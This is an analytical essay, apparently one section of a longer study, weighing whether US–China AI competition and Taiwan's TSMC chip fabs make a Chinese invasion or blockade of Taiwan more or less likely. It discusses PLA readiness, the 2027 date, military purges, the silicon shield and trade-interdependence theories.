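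China is much stronger in missiles and aircraft. The Department of Defense estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, far enough to threaten American bases in Japan and Guam. Many Chinese fighters can reach Taiwan without refuelling. The department is less sure that the PLA's services could work together quickly enough to check what they had hit and strike it again. Supply is harder to judge from outside because, although the PLA has a dedicated logistics force that practises delivering fuel, ammunition and medical care, China last fought a real war in 1979.

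Beijing would also have to guess who else would fight. The Pentagon thinks Chinese leaders see their forces improving but remain unsure they could take Taiwan while holding off the United States. Japan matters too, because American forces would operate from bases there. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, described a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, a legal category that can justify military action. Beijing responded with angry statements, cancelled flights and a ban on Japanese seafood.

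An invasion could fail at any of these points, which keeps p low even when each part looks promising. Suppose the chance is 80% that China gets its army across, 80% that it controls the air, 80% that it keeps its troops supplied, and 60% that the United States stays out or loses. If the four are independent, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 31%. If new ships raised the first figure to 95%, the total would rise to only 36%. Raising the last figure to 90% instead would bring it to 46%. These numbers are invented, and the four are not independent, since American submarines would sink ferries if the United States joined the war. Still, a change in Beijing's view of whether the United States would fight and win could matter more than several years of shipbuilding.

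A blockade would require far less military readiness than an invasion, because no army would need to land on Taiwan. China would use ships, aircraft and missiles to cut off Taiwan's imports for weeks or months, and might seize some of the small islands near its own coast. The PLA has already rehearsed closing the main ports. But Taipei could refuse to give in, and Washington would have time to organise a response.

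A blockade would be enough to keep Taiwan's chips from the United States, without an invasion. So if AI competition had made Beijing badly want to do that, a shortage of landing ships would not explain why it has held off. The likely reasons are the harm to China's own economy and the danger of war with the United States.

### Where the 2027 date comes from

According to the Pentagon, China's military leaders set a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, at an internal meeting in late 2019, and Beijing announced it in October 2020. Beijing has not published what the goal requires, but the Pentagon thinks it includes being able to win a war over Taiwan with acceptable losses, even if the United States fights.

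Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of US forces in the Pacific, made the 2027 date famous. On 9 March 2021 he told a Senate committee that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions and that the threat would be manifest "in the next six years". Two years later William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027 (Altman, 2026, *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong On China’s Ability*). Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to attack in that year or any other (吳, 2026, *2027「戴維森窗口」將至 戴維森：「希望我是錯的」*), a caveat that many retellings omit.

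The goal therefore predates the first broad US chip controls by almost three years, and it also predates ChatGPT. The technology rivalry had already begun, with Washington blacklisting the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei in May 2019, but nobody in either government was yet talking about a race to AGI. The anniversary is enough to explain the choice of year.

Armies prepare for wars that their governments may never choose to fight, as the United States is doing now. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said on 27 October 2026 that his forces were still working to the 2027 date. He described it as a deadline for being prepared, not a forecast of war, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony. A deadline for readiness, whether Clark's or Xi's, is not proof that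 either country will start a war in 2027.

US intelligence agencies drew this distinction in their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the one a reporter raised with the Taiwan Affairs Office. They judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, and that Chinese officials know a landing would carry a high risk of failure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that this assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's remarks. Given his caveat, it is consistent with what he actually said.

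The agencies expect Beijing to weigh the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention. This list, which they don't present as complete, includes neither AI nor chips. When they discuss Taiwan, they mention semiconductors only as something a war would disrupt, though elsewhere they note that China is trying to depend less on the United States for chips and AI. One passage could support the view that AI competition affects China's decisions about Taiwan. It describes Beijing's threat of force as partly a response to what Chinese leaders see as an American attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise, and those leaders regard chip controls as part of the same attempt.

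The Washington Times (2026) complained that the agencies had minimised the threat. The Prospect Foundation, a think tank in Taipei, makes a better point: the unclassified assessment covers only an invasion, so its finding that China has no plan to invade in 2027 doesn't rule out a plan to blockade Taiwan.

Ningrong Liu, who grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, goes further than the agencies and calls the countdown a mirage. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) cites the new railways and industrial parks along the Fujian coast and a large new airport three kilometres from the Taiwanese island of Kinmen. A government expecting war soon would be unlikely to invest so much within artillery range. This is reasonable but not very strong evidence of what Beijing expects, because armies can also use railways and airports, and officials who plan industrial parks are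 unlikely to know what Xi has told his generals.

Davidson said in November 2026 that he hoped he had been wrong. He thinks that if he was, it will be because deterrence worked, and he cites American missiles in the Philippines, Japan's doubling of its defence spending as a share of its economy, and Taiwan's longer military service. This makes his warning very hard to test. If 2027 passes without an attack, people who think Beijing never meant to attack and people who think it was deterred will both believe they were right.

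### The purges

Xi has meanwhile removed much of the PLA's leadership. The campaign first targeted corruption in weapons buying and in the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles. One defence minister lost his post in 2023, and the PLA's top political officer came under investigation in 2024. In January 2026 the investigations extended to General Zhang Youxia, Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission and long his closest military ally, and to General Liu Zhenli.

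Both men lost their seats on the state version of the commission in August (The News International, *China removes top generals from Military Commission*, 2026). Their expulsion for alleged disloyalty and corruption was announced on 21 September (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*, 2026). In October the party's Central Committee removed 34 of its full and alternate members. About half of those named in 星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) are military officers. Five of the commission's seven seats are now empty. Its one remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, joined the Politburo at the October meeting (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026).

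Analysts disagree about how the purges affect the risk of war. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told The Straits Times (*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026) that she finds it hard to imagine upheaval on this scale not causing problems for a full-scale operation against Taiwan. Zhang Youxia was also the most senior officer with combat experience. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official, argues that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective. Osman partly agrees, since she thinks Xi has accepted disruption now in return for discipline later. James Char, a scholar in Singapore, stresses that Xi has tightened his control over the military and, through it, the party.

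These readings conflict less than they seem to. The purges probably make a landing less likely to succeed for the next year or two, because a landing needs experienced commanders who can coordinate several services. They matter less for patrols, missile strikes or a blockade. New generals have already taken over key commands, although CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers apparently hold many other senior posts. If the new generals prove competent and honest, the PLA could be more dangerous by 2030 than it would have been under Zhang.

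The more worrying effect is on the advice Xi receives. The p in the rule is Beijing's estimate of its chance of winning, which may differ from the real chance. Officers who have just seen their superiors purged have a strong reason to report that preparations are going well. A purge could therefore lower China's real chance of winning while raising Xi's estimate of it.

### McKinney and Harris on the restraints that have decayed

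The purges are less reassuring if readiness is only one of the things holding Beijing back. In *Deterrence Gap*, a US Army War College monograph, McKinney and Harris (2024) argue that many factors together held China back for decades and that most of them have weakened. They put the probability of a major invasion within ten years towards the upper end of the 51–80% range, but only 10% of specialists in a survey they cite thought an invasion likely.

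They identify four changes that make war more likely:

- "One China" is failing as a form of words that lets Beijing, Taipei and Washington live with their disagreement.
- China's economic growth is slowing.
- The United States is cutting China out of the world's chip supply chain and moving chipmaking to its own soil.
- The military balance gives China an opportunity that will later close.

Only the third change McKinney and Harris describe, the loss of the silicon shield, is about the technology rivalry. It lowers C without making anyone in Beijing want Taiwan more, unlike the motives that most versions of the AI-link view propose. Their forecast doesn't depend on it alone, because the other three changes would point the same way without it.

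They look at measurable trends instead of guessing at Xi's psychology, so they avoid relying on a lot of bad evidence. But a trend in chip supply affects a decision only if the decision-makers care about it, and trends can't establish that they do.

The window of opportunity also looks less clear than it did in January 2024. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) cites a consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. A country that is outspending its rival can hope for better odds later. But Taiwan and Japan are both rearming, and spending totals alone don't show which side is gaining faster.

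The lack of an invasion since they wrote is only weak evidence against their forecast. If they meant a 75% chance over ten years, with the risk spread evenly, the chance of no invasion in the first 2.9 years would be 0.25 to the power of 0.29, or about 67%. They put the greatest danger in the mid-to-late 2020s, so the next three years will test their forecast much better than the last three have.

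### AI as a weapon and AI as a motive

AI is also part of military readiness. One of the PLA's stated aims for 2027 is to speed up "intelligentization", its term for using AI in warfare. Its main concept for fighting the United States, multi-domain precision warfare, relies on linking sensors and commanders across all its services. AI would sort the data and help find weak points in American forces quickly enough to strike them. The PLA also uses drones that could support a landing. The Department of Defense is almost certain that the PLA is working to add AI to its wargames.

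Wargames matter more to the PLA than to most large militaries because so few of its officers have seen combat. It has units that imitate American equipment and tactics, and it wants simulations that let commanders compare plans. Chinese leaders might learn from good simulations how badly an invasion could go, but bad simulations might make them overconfident by producing precise-looking numbers that support mistaken hopes, particularly if the officers supplying the data are afraid to disappoint Xi.

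None of this shows that China would go to war because of AI. An army can buy drones to take a beach without fighting over AI. AI changes p when it is used as a weapon, while AI competition changes V or W when it is a motive for war. Analysts who discuss AI and Taiwan together often start with AI as a weapon and end up treating it as a motive.

China's military readiness and its motive to attack can push in opposite directions. If Chinese AI caught up with America's, the PLA would probably fight better, which makes an attack more attractive, but Beijing would have less reason to attack out of fear of a permanent American lead. If America pulled far ahead, that fear would grow while China's odds of winning got worse, at least once the United States and Taiwan had put the better AI into their own forces. US chip controls may similarly cause resentment while making an attack less likely to work,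 if they slow China's military modernisation, as Washington partly intended.

### Does readiness explain the timing better than technology rivalry?

Readiness and rivalry predict different things about how China would prepare, so some existing evidence can help to separate them.

| What to look at | If readiness sets the timing | If AI rivalry sets the timing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
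| Landing ships | Beijing builds steadily and waits until it has enough | A rush of building after October 2022 | No large expansion by the end of 2024 |
| The 2027 goal | Stays put, or slips if preparations go badly | Moves earlier after American advances in AI | No public change |
| Senior commanders | Xi replaces poor ones, then waits for the new ones to settle in | Xi avoids upheaval that costs time | Five of seven top seats empty |
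| First large use of force | A landing or blockade once the PLA can sustain it | A hasty operation aimed at chip exports | Neither |

The purges are the best evidence in the table of how urgently Xi views Taiwan. Char expects the commission's empty seats to stay empty until the party congress in late 2027. If Xi feared that an American AI lead would soon put Taiwan out of reach, he would be unlikely to spend 2026 removing his top commanders. He may have removed Zhang because preparations were going too slowly, which would suggest some impatience, but rebuilding the high command takes years.

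The US chip controls are at most one of several reasons for the PLA's revision of its top-level strategy. The revision probably began in late 2022, about when Washington announced the controls, and Chinese military writers have since shown anxiety that American competition will disrupt China's development. Both facts fit the view that AI competition affects China's decisions about Taiwan. But the same writers also dwell on the war in Ukraine and on US defence strategies that name China as the main challenge, and the Pentagon expects the revision to be fairly minor.

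Readiness doesn't fully explain China's decisions about war. Mao sent troops against the Americans in Korea in October 1950 with almost no air cover, and a Taiwanese declaration of independence might force Beijing to fight before it was ready. Leaders also partly choose how ready their military is. If fear of American AI led Xi to pay for more landing ships, a later invasion would seem to result from readiness even though that fear was behind it. The order to be ready by 2027 is too old to have come from that fear, but a future order could.

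The PLA's chances also determine how much any other motive can matter. In the earlier example where V is 100, C is 52 and W is 0, Beijing attacks if p, the PLA's chance of winning, is above C/V, or 52%. If that chance is 30%, AI competition would have to add more than 73 points to V to cause an attack, which is far too much for a secondary motive. If it is 50%, just over 4 points would be enough. So even if AI competition had no influence on Beijing's decisions while the PLA was unready, it could have some in 2030, when the landing ships and the new generals may be in place.

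## Do Taiwan's chip factories draw Beijing towards war or hold it back?

If the PLA became strong enough to take Taiwan, it could take TSMC's fabs as well. Whether that gives Beijing another reason to attack depends mostly on whether the fabs would still work after a war. If they wouldn't, China would also lose the chips it now buys from Taiwan, which is a reason to hold back.

### TSMC as a prize

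Taking Taiwan might look like a short cut to advanced chipmaking, because China can't easily build its own TSMC. *Taiwan, Chips, and Geopolitics*, a December 2020 article by John Lee and Jan-Peter Kleinhans in The Diplomat, explains that more than 20 companies had factories for the most advanced chips in the late 1990s, but only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung did by 2020. A single chipmaking machine could contain 100,000 parts and cost over $120 million. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was introducing each new generation of chips about four years after TSMC.

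*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes how Beijing might try this without invading. In the scenario, the PLA starts live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027 and keeps stopping and restarting them. Beijing makes ships and aircraft bound for the island go to Chinese ports and airports for inspection. Insurers warn shipping companies away, food and fuel run low, and Washington declines to force a way through. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. On 1 August, Chinese state investors offer to buy 51% of the company and promise safe passage for all traffic once the deal closes.

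Beijing would then control the supply of the world's best chips. It could stop TSMC from investing in Arizona and press foreign suppliers to move to the mainland. It could also keep selling to American companies, which would give them a reason to lobby against confronting China.

Collins and Erickson call this a "low-probability, high-impact" event, and the share sale is the least convincing part of it. TSMC's chairman couldn't sell 51% of the company because he doesn't own that stake. US-based investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei, and the largest single shareholder was a Taiwanese government fund. Taipei has also blocked much smaller deals. In 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed Chinese firm, offered to buy stakes in three Taiwanese chip testing and packaging companies, and none of the deals got through the government's security review. Taipei would probably allow the sale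 of TSMC only if it had already given in to Beijing on many other issues.

### The proposal to destroy the fabs

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought, so they wanted to deter Beijing by making victory useless. Chinese factories supplied only 6% of the chips China used in 2020. In their view, losing TSMC would therefore cripple the country's high-tech industry in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years.

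McKinney and Harris suggest that Taiwan might make Beijing believe the threat by setting up a mechanism that would go off automatically once an invasion was certain. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers, and Taiwan could announce that its missiles would also hit SMIC's plant in Shanghai. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that supplied Germany. They want Taiwan to be "not wantable", as Mao called it in 1975 when he told Henry Kissinger why he wouldn't take the island back just then.

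McKinney and Harris concede that none of their punishments would deter Beijing on its own, and that Taiwanese would have serious doubts about the plan. The plan also has a gap, because a blockade would not set off the mechanism as an invasion would.

David Sacks, a researcher (not the White House adviser of the same name), replied in 2023 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He pointed out that talk of destroying TSMC, which was meant to frighten Beijing, had already given it a way to turn Taiwanese against the United States. In February 2023 Chinese state media began discussing an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase a month later.

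Another reply, The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead. But Sacks's main objection was that destroying the fabs is unnecessary, because they would stop working for China anyway.

### Why a captured fab would stop working

Michael Turton gives the most detailed account of how this would happen, in The National Interest, and other writers add to it. A captured fab would face several problems, roughly in this order:

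- It would lose electricity. Turton writes that lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, collect dust and other contaminants if they stand idle for even a few days. Experts have told him that TSMC's staff might not be able to restore the machines without foreign help even in peacetime.
- It would run short of water, because fighting or sabotage could damage Taiwan's dams and pipes. Turton says that TSMC has trucks to bring it more than 150,000 tons a day. That would take 7,500 loads of 20 tons, so the figure is probably closer to the company's total use. Either way, the army would want the trucks.
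- Many engineers would flee, join the army or die. Collins and Erickson add that those who stayed could ruin production by working a little carelessly, which a manager would find hard to prove.
- Chemicals would stop arriving. Japanese firms supply much of what a fab consumes, including the compound that polishes the silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern.
- The machines would need parts and repairs that China couldn't provide. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. American companies such as Applied Materials make the tools that lay down very thin films of material and find tiny defects.
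- Even a fab that ran perfectly would need customers and other factories. Taiwan News points out that chips are useless until someone has tested and packaged them, and that American companies design most of the advanced ones.

China could repair the power and water supply within a few years. Losing the foreign suppliers would be a longer-lasting problem, so the value of a captured fab depends largely on whether those suppliers' governments would stop them from supplying it.

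After an invasion, the supply of parts to Taiwan's fabs would probably be cut off. The fabs would already have stopped, so withholding parts would do no further harm to Apple or Nvidia. In Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*, Dmitri Alperovitch recommends telling Beijing in advance that it could never run the fabs. That threat is easier to believe than a threat by Taiwan to destroy its own best industry.

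If Taiwan gave in without a fight, its fabs would still be running and every large economy would still be buying from them. A government that cut off supplies to TSMC would be cutting off its own chips. Collins and Erickson think that American allies might well refuse to do so, and note that US policymakers avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for more than a year because they feared the economic effects at home. TSMC is therefore worth far more to Beijing if it can take Taiwan by pressure than if it has to fight, so a desire for the fabs would be a reason to coerce Taiwan without invading.

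Under the rule for weighing motives, the prospect of capturing fabs adds little to the case for invading. Suppose working fabs would add 20 points to V, but Beijing gives them only a 10% chance of working after a war. They then add 2 points to V, and because Beijing gets those points only if it wins, they make an attack 1 point more attractive at even odds. Beijing was 2 points short of attacking in the earlier example of a less damaging war, so it would still wait. If it gave the fabs a 50% chance of surviving, they would make an attack 5 points more attractive, which would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that the fabs would tip the decision only if a Chinese leader were much more optimistic about their survival than the engineering justifies.

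Such a leader is possible, particularly if his officials are afraid to give him bad news. McKinney has argued that China could also learn from the captured EUV machines and come out of the war as a self-sufficient chip superpower. But China is already getting some of that knowledge without a war. According to The Decoder, scientists in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using second-hand parts and help from former ASML engineers.

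### Would Beijing want another dependent chipmaker?

After describing TSMC's importance, Lee and Kleinhans argued in The Diplomat's *Would China Invade Taiwan for TSMC?* that China would not invade for the company. They expected Beijing to rely on political and economic pressure, and to attack only if the political stakes outweighed the military risks. The fabs would then be a "collateral benefit" of a war Beijing had started for other reasons.

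They thought the most important reason was that Xi wants China to be independent in core technologies. TSMC can't provide that, because it depends on American, European and Japanese suppliers. Seizing TSMC would give China another company that Washington could cut off, and would probably end whatever foreign help SMIC still had.

Lee and Kleinhans correctly expected Chinese chip designers to rely less and less on TSMC. They also expected Beijing to avoid gambles because it wanted to keep its access to foreign technology. That reason for caution is weaker now that the United States has closed off much of that access.

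Beijing may now be planning to bar Chinese firms from using foreign chip factories. The Financial Times reported the proposal on 21 July 2026, citing two unnamed people involved in the discussions. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to The Express Tribune's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026). Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the proposal as evidence that Beijing isn't after Taiwan's factories.

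In that report, the proposal is an export control. China's Commerce Ministry was asking companies how to keep Chinese technology out of Western hands. Besides the limit on foreign chipmakers, it was considering whether to restrict foreigners from downloading Chinese AI models or buying Chinese start-ups. It had not decided on any of these measures. Reuters lists Qualcomm with TSMC as a foreign chipmaker, but Qualcomm mainly designs chips and has other firms make them, so the plan may have been vague or the summary imprecise.

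The proposal therefore seems to have been meant to protect Chinese designs, and reducing reliance on Taiwan would have been partly a side effect. It would still hurt some firms. Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* notes that SMIC would gain orders to pay for its research, while Chinese designers would lose access to TSMC's better production. Huawei would lose little, because Taiwan put both Huawei and SMIC on its export control list in June 2025.

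Hsiao's inference is reasonable but not strong. Beijing could want its firms to stop relying on TSMC because it has no plans to seize the fabs. It could equally expect the United States to cut those firms off, or expect a war to stop the fabs even if nobody intended that. A sensible planner who hoped to capture TSMC would also want a substitute in case the attempt failed. The proposal is evidence against the idea that Beijing is relying on captured fabs to supply its AI industry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing is willing to fight.

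### The silicon shield and China's shrinking stake

The silicon shield is supposed to restrain Beijing in two ways. China would lose Taiwan's chips in a war, which raises C, and the United States might fight to keep them, which lowers p. US export controls weaken only the first restraint.

Beijing has acted as though it values Taiwan's chips. After Pelosi's visit in August 2022, it punished Taiwan economically, mostly by stopping imports of farm products, but didn't target chips. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) attributes this to China's reliance on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-end chips. But Beijing might exempt chips from trade sanctions and still be willing to lose access to them in a war.

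Taiwan's history suggests that chips are not the main thing holding Beijing back. China did not invade in the nearly four decades before TSMC was founded, and Chinese military pressure increased sharply around 2022 even though Chinese firms relied heavily on Taiwan's chip factories at the time.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, Sacks therefore gives the shield only a small role. He accepts that the chips help deter China, because they would make a war more damaging to it. But he expects Beijing to attack if Taiwan formally declares independence, whatever the harm to China's economy. If he is right, the shield matters mainly when Beijing has a real choice about whether and when to fight.

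Export controls reduce what Beijing would lose by attacking Taiwan. Sweden's threat to destroy its iron mines had some deterrent force because Germany could keep buying the ore as long as it left Sweden alone. If Washington withholds Taiwan's chips even in peacetime, Beijing doesn't get that benefit from leaving Taiwan alone.

China now relies less on TSMC's AI chips. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would hold 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three companies began moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers after the American rule of November 2026. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips,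 so each cancelled order slightly reduces what China would lose in a war.

Taiwan's chip factories would have lost some of their power to deter Beijing even without the US export controls. Beijing had targets for self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, and The Decoder reports that it now requires companies seeking permits for new fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. China has also built up about half of the world's capacity for older kinds of chips, most of which the controls never covered.

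What remains is still large, because Chinese factories also put Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars. Chips were also never the largest part of C. A war could bring sanctions, a collapse in trade and fighting with the United States, all of which would hurt China even if it made every chip it needed.

A small reduction in C can still matter more than the hope of capturing the fabs. In the earlier example where C is 52, suppose the loss of Taiwan's chips accounts for 5 of those points. If export controls and Chinese chipmaking removed 3 of the 5, C would fall to 49, and Beijing would go from 2 points short of attacking to 1 point in favour. The hope of capturing the fabs added only 1 point in the same example. If chips affect the decision at all, it is probably mainly because the prospect of losing them deters Beijing less than it did.

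### Copeland's theory and the oil embargo of 1941

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, offers a different reason to worry about cutting China off. He thinks trade's effect on peace depends on whether leaders expect the trade to continue, while many scholars have argued that trade keeps the peace because countries don't want to lose it. A country that relies on imports and expects to keep getting them has good reason to behave moderately. If its leaders come to expect that others will cut it off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to fight while they still can.

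The theory fits into W, the value of waiting. Let e be the chance that trade stays open, B the benefit if it does, and A the harm of adjusting if it doesn't. Trade then contributes

eB − (1 − e)A

to the value of waiting. Take invented values of 10 for B and 6 for A. If Beijing is 90% sure that trade will stay open, the contribution is 8.4. If its confidence falls to 30%, the contribution is −1.2, so W has dropped by 9.6 points although not one shipment has stopped. A less dependent country has less to fear. With B and A both halved, the same loss of confidence lowers W by only 4.8 points.

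Copeland's main analogy is with Japan, which had grown by trading with the Western powers. In the 1930s those powers retreated into closed economic blocs. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and President Franklin Roosevelt responded by cutting off the American oil on which Japan's economy and navy depended. Japan attacked the United States that December and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Copeland warned that Chinese leaders might likewise take Taiwan "to avoid long-term economic decline" if they suspected that Washington would cut off China's access to the island's chips. He cited Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC as a sign that this was not far-fetched.

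Copeland's article appeared on 23 August 2022. Six weeks later the United States announced its first broad export controls, which cut China off from the most advanced AI chips made in Taiwan. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the controls, whereas Japan went to war a little over four months after the 1941 US oil embargo.

That is fair evidence against the strong form of the warning, but not a full test, because the controls left China free to buy most other chips and Washington later let Nvidia sell some of the restricted ones. Copeland had similarly advised continuing to send China chips but not the machines that make them.

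The analogy also breaks down in ways that matter for Taiwan:

- Japan could pump oil from the wells it captured, even damaged ones. China probably couldn't run a captured fab, so conquest wouldn't restore what the controls had taken away.
- Japan's oil stocks ran down every month, so each month of waiting left it weaker. China makes more of its own chips every year, which is a reason to wait.
- The embargo threatened to stop Japan's warships and aircraft. Most weapons work with older chips, which China can make for itself.
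- Japan was already four years into a war in China and would have had to give up its conquests to get the oil back. Beijing can get some relief from chip controls by bargaining, as its rare-earth controls showed in 2025.

The most important difference is probably the effect of waiting. A leader who expects his chip supply to improve has no reason to fight over it this year. That would change if China's chipmakers stopped progressing while American AI kept improving, and Beijing concluded that it would never catch up.

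The analogy still holds in one respect. Many Japanese leaders knew they would probably lose a long war against the United States, but they attacked anyway because they thought the alternative was slow strangulation. So the poor odds of running a captured fab would not necessarily deter a Chinese leader who felt equally trapped.

Copeland makes a weaker claim about his other recent case, Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Companies found large gas deposits in eastern Ukraine in 2010, which could have ended Russia's hold over Ukraine's energy and reduced Russian influence in Europe. He thinks this reinforced President Vladimir Putin's decision to invade, but that the main causes were fear for Russia's security and a wish to rebuild an empire. The careful form of the AI-link view is the same kind of claim about chips and Taiwan.

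The theory in Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* is easy to illustrate but hard to test, because historians can nearly always find a leader who worried about trade before a war. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on diplomatic history and security studies, agreed with Copeland that economic issues are central to world politics but had doubts about the book's theory and research design.

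### Pham and Scholten on chokepoints

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that whether trade restrains a country depends less on the amount of trade than on whether it involves goods that nobody can replace or capture. Russia found other buyers for its energy after 2022, and a conqueror can take over an oil field or a wheat field. But no country can take over the whole process of making an advanced chip, because the software, chemicals and machines come from several countries.

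Their article draws on a peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). The study uses qualitative comparative analysis to examine all international crises and whether each one escalated. This method records whether each case has certain features and looks for combinations that regularly go with an outcome, but it doesn't estimate how much each feature adds. The study finds that trade in complex supply chains generally makes countries safer, and explains that a conqueror who seizes a factory can't also seize the parts and materials that come from elsewhere. A case study of semiconductors traces how this might work between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

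Pham and Scholten propose replacing the silicon shield with a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. They argue that if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have an incentive to invade, because it could seize the fabs, run them and catch up at once. TSMC's dependence on companies like ASML makes seizing the fabs pointless. They also warn that countries could make peace less secure by moving chip production back home.

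Their findings support the replies to the argument that Beijing might attack to capture the factories, but are weaker evidence that chips prevent a war. The research covers only crises, so it leaves out disputes that trade kept from becoming crises and could miss part of trade's effect. Countries that build complicated products together tend to be friendly already, which could make supply chains seem to prevent more conflict than they do. No earlier crisis closely resembles this one, in which a nuclear-armed state claims the territory where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

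TSMC's dependence on foreign machines and chemicals makes it a poor prize, which removes one reason to attack but does not deter an attack that Beijing wants to make for other reasons. To deter that, foreign governments would have to threaten to take away something China still has, such as servicing for the older foreign machines in its fabs. A threat to withhold EUV machines after an invasion adds nothing, because China already cannot buy them. Each restriction of this kind that Washington imposes in peacetime leaves it with one fewer to threaten.

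If Chinese companies learned to make and service all the tools that chipmaking requires, China might be able to run captured fabs, and cutting off foreign supplies would no longer be much of a threat. But by then China could also equip its own fabs and would need TSMC's much less.

### Can chips be irrelevant and still prevent a war?

People who hold the political-drivers view often say that Beijing doesn't care about Taiwan's chips. If that's true, the chips neither tempt Beijing to attack nor deter it, and Taiwan has no silicon shield for US export controls to weaken. Someone who relies on the shield to keep Taiwan safe therefore can't dismiss the risk from export controls by saying that chips don't matter to Beijing.

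Sacks mostly avoids this contradiction by playing down both effects. He thinks the prospect of gaining TSMC is unlikely to drive Beijing to war and the prospect of a ruined chip industry is unlikely to stop it, though he calls Taiwan's chips a brake. Turton is less consistent. He calls TSMC irrelevant, but also says Beijing could threaten to destroy the fabs unless Taiwan surrendered. That would make them quite useful to Beijing in a blockade.

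But the two effects don't have to be equally strong, because a war can deprive China of something it could never have captured. The table shows what follows from three assumptions.

| Assumption | Do the fabs attract an attack? | Do they restrain one? | What US export controls do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing doesn't care about the chips | No | No | Nothing |
| Beijing wants the chips, but a war would ruin the fabs | Hardly | Yes, while China can still buy the chips | Reduce the restraint |
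| Beijing wants the chips and thinks it could run captured fabs | Yes | Only a little | Increase the attraction |

The middle row fits the evidence best. Beijing plainly cares about its supply of chips, since it protects that supply in trade disputes and spends heavily to replace it. For engineering reasons, China is very unlikely to be able to run the fabs after an invasion. A war would probably ruin TSMC, which makes it a poor prize and also gives the silicon shield whatever strength it has.

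On that reading, Taiwan's fabs give Beijing slightly more reason to avoid a war than to start one, but that reason is weakening as China buys less from them. This considers only what China would gain or lose from using the chips itself, and a Chinese leader who wanted to deny them to the United States would not need working fabs.

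## Would Beijing attack Taiwan to stop the United States from winning in AI?

Destroying or blockading TSMC's fabs would deny chips to the United States as surely as capturing them would. The engineering problems that would make captured fabs of little use to Beijing therefore don't rule out an attack meant to slow American AI.

### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick made the fullest case for this motive in August 2025. They described the American lead in AI as narrow and due largely to better chips. Chinese labs were only a few months behind, with plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but they were short of computing power. The head of Huawei's cloud business acknowledged the shortage in 2024, and it forced the Chinese lab DeepSeek to delay a model.

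If Taiwan's chips stopped coming, the American lead in AI might disappear. But Beijing's chance to cause this would not last, because TSMC is building plants in the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that America could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Until then, Beijing could take Taiwan and hold back American AI with the same attack, but afterwards it would gain much less from cutting off the supply.

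They add that Beijing's milder means of pressure may be becoming less effective. Its rare-earth controls have worked well, for example, but may give it less leverage over time. Several political dates also fall within the window: the PLA's 2027 readiness goal, a party congress late that year that may be Xi's last as leader, and the 2028 presidential elections in Taiwan and the United States.

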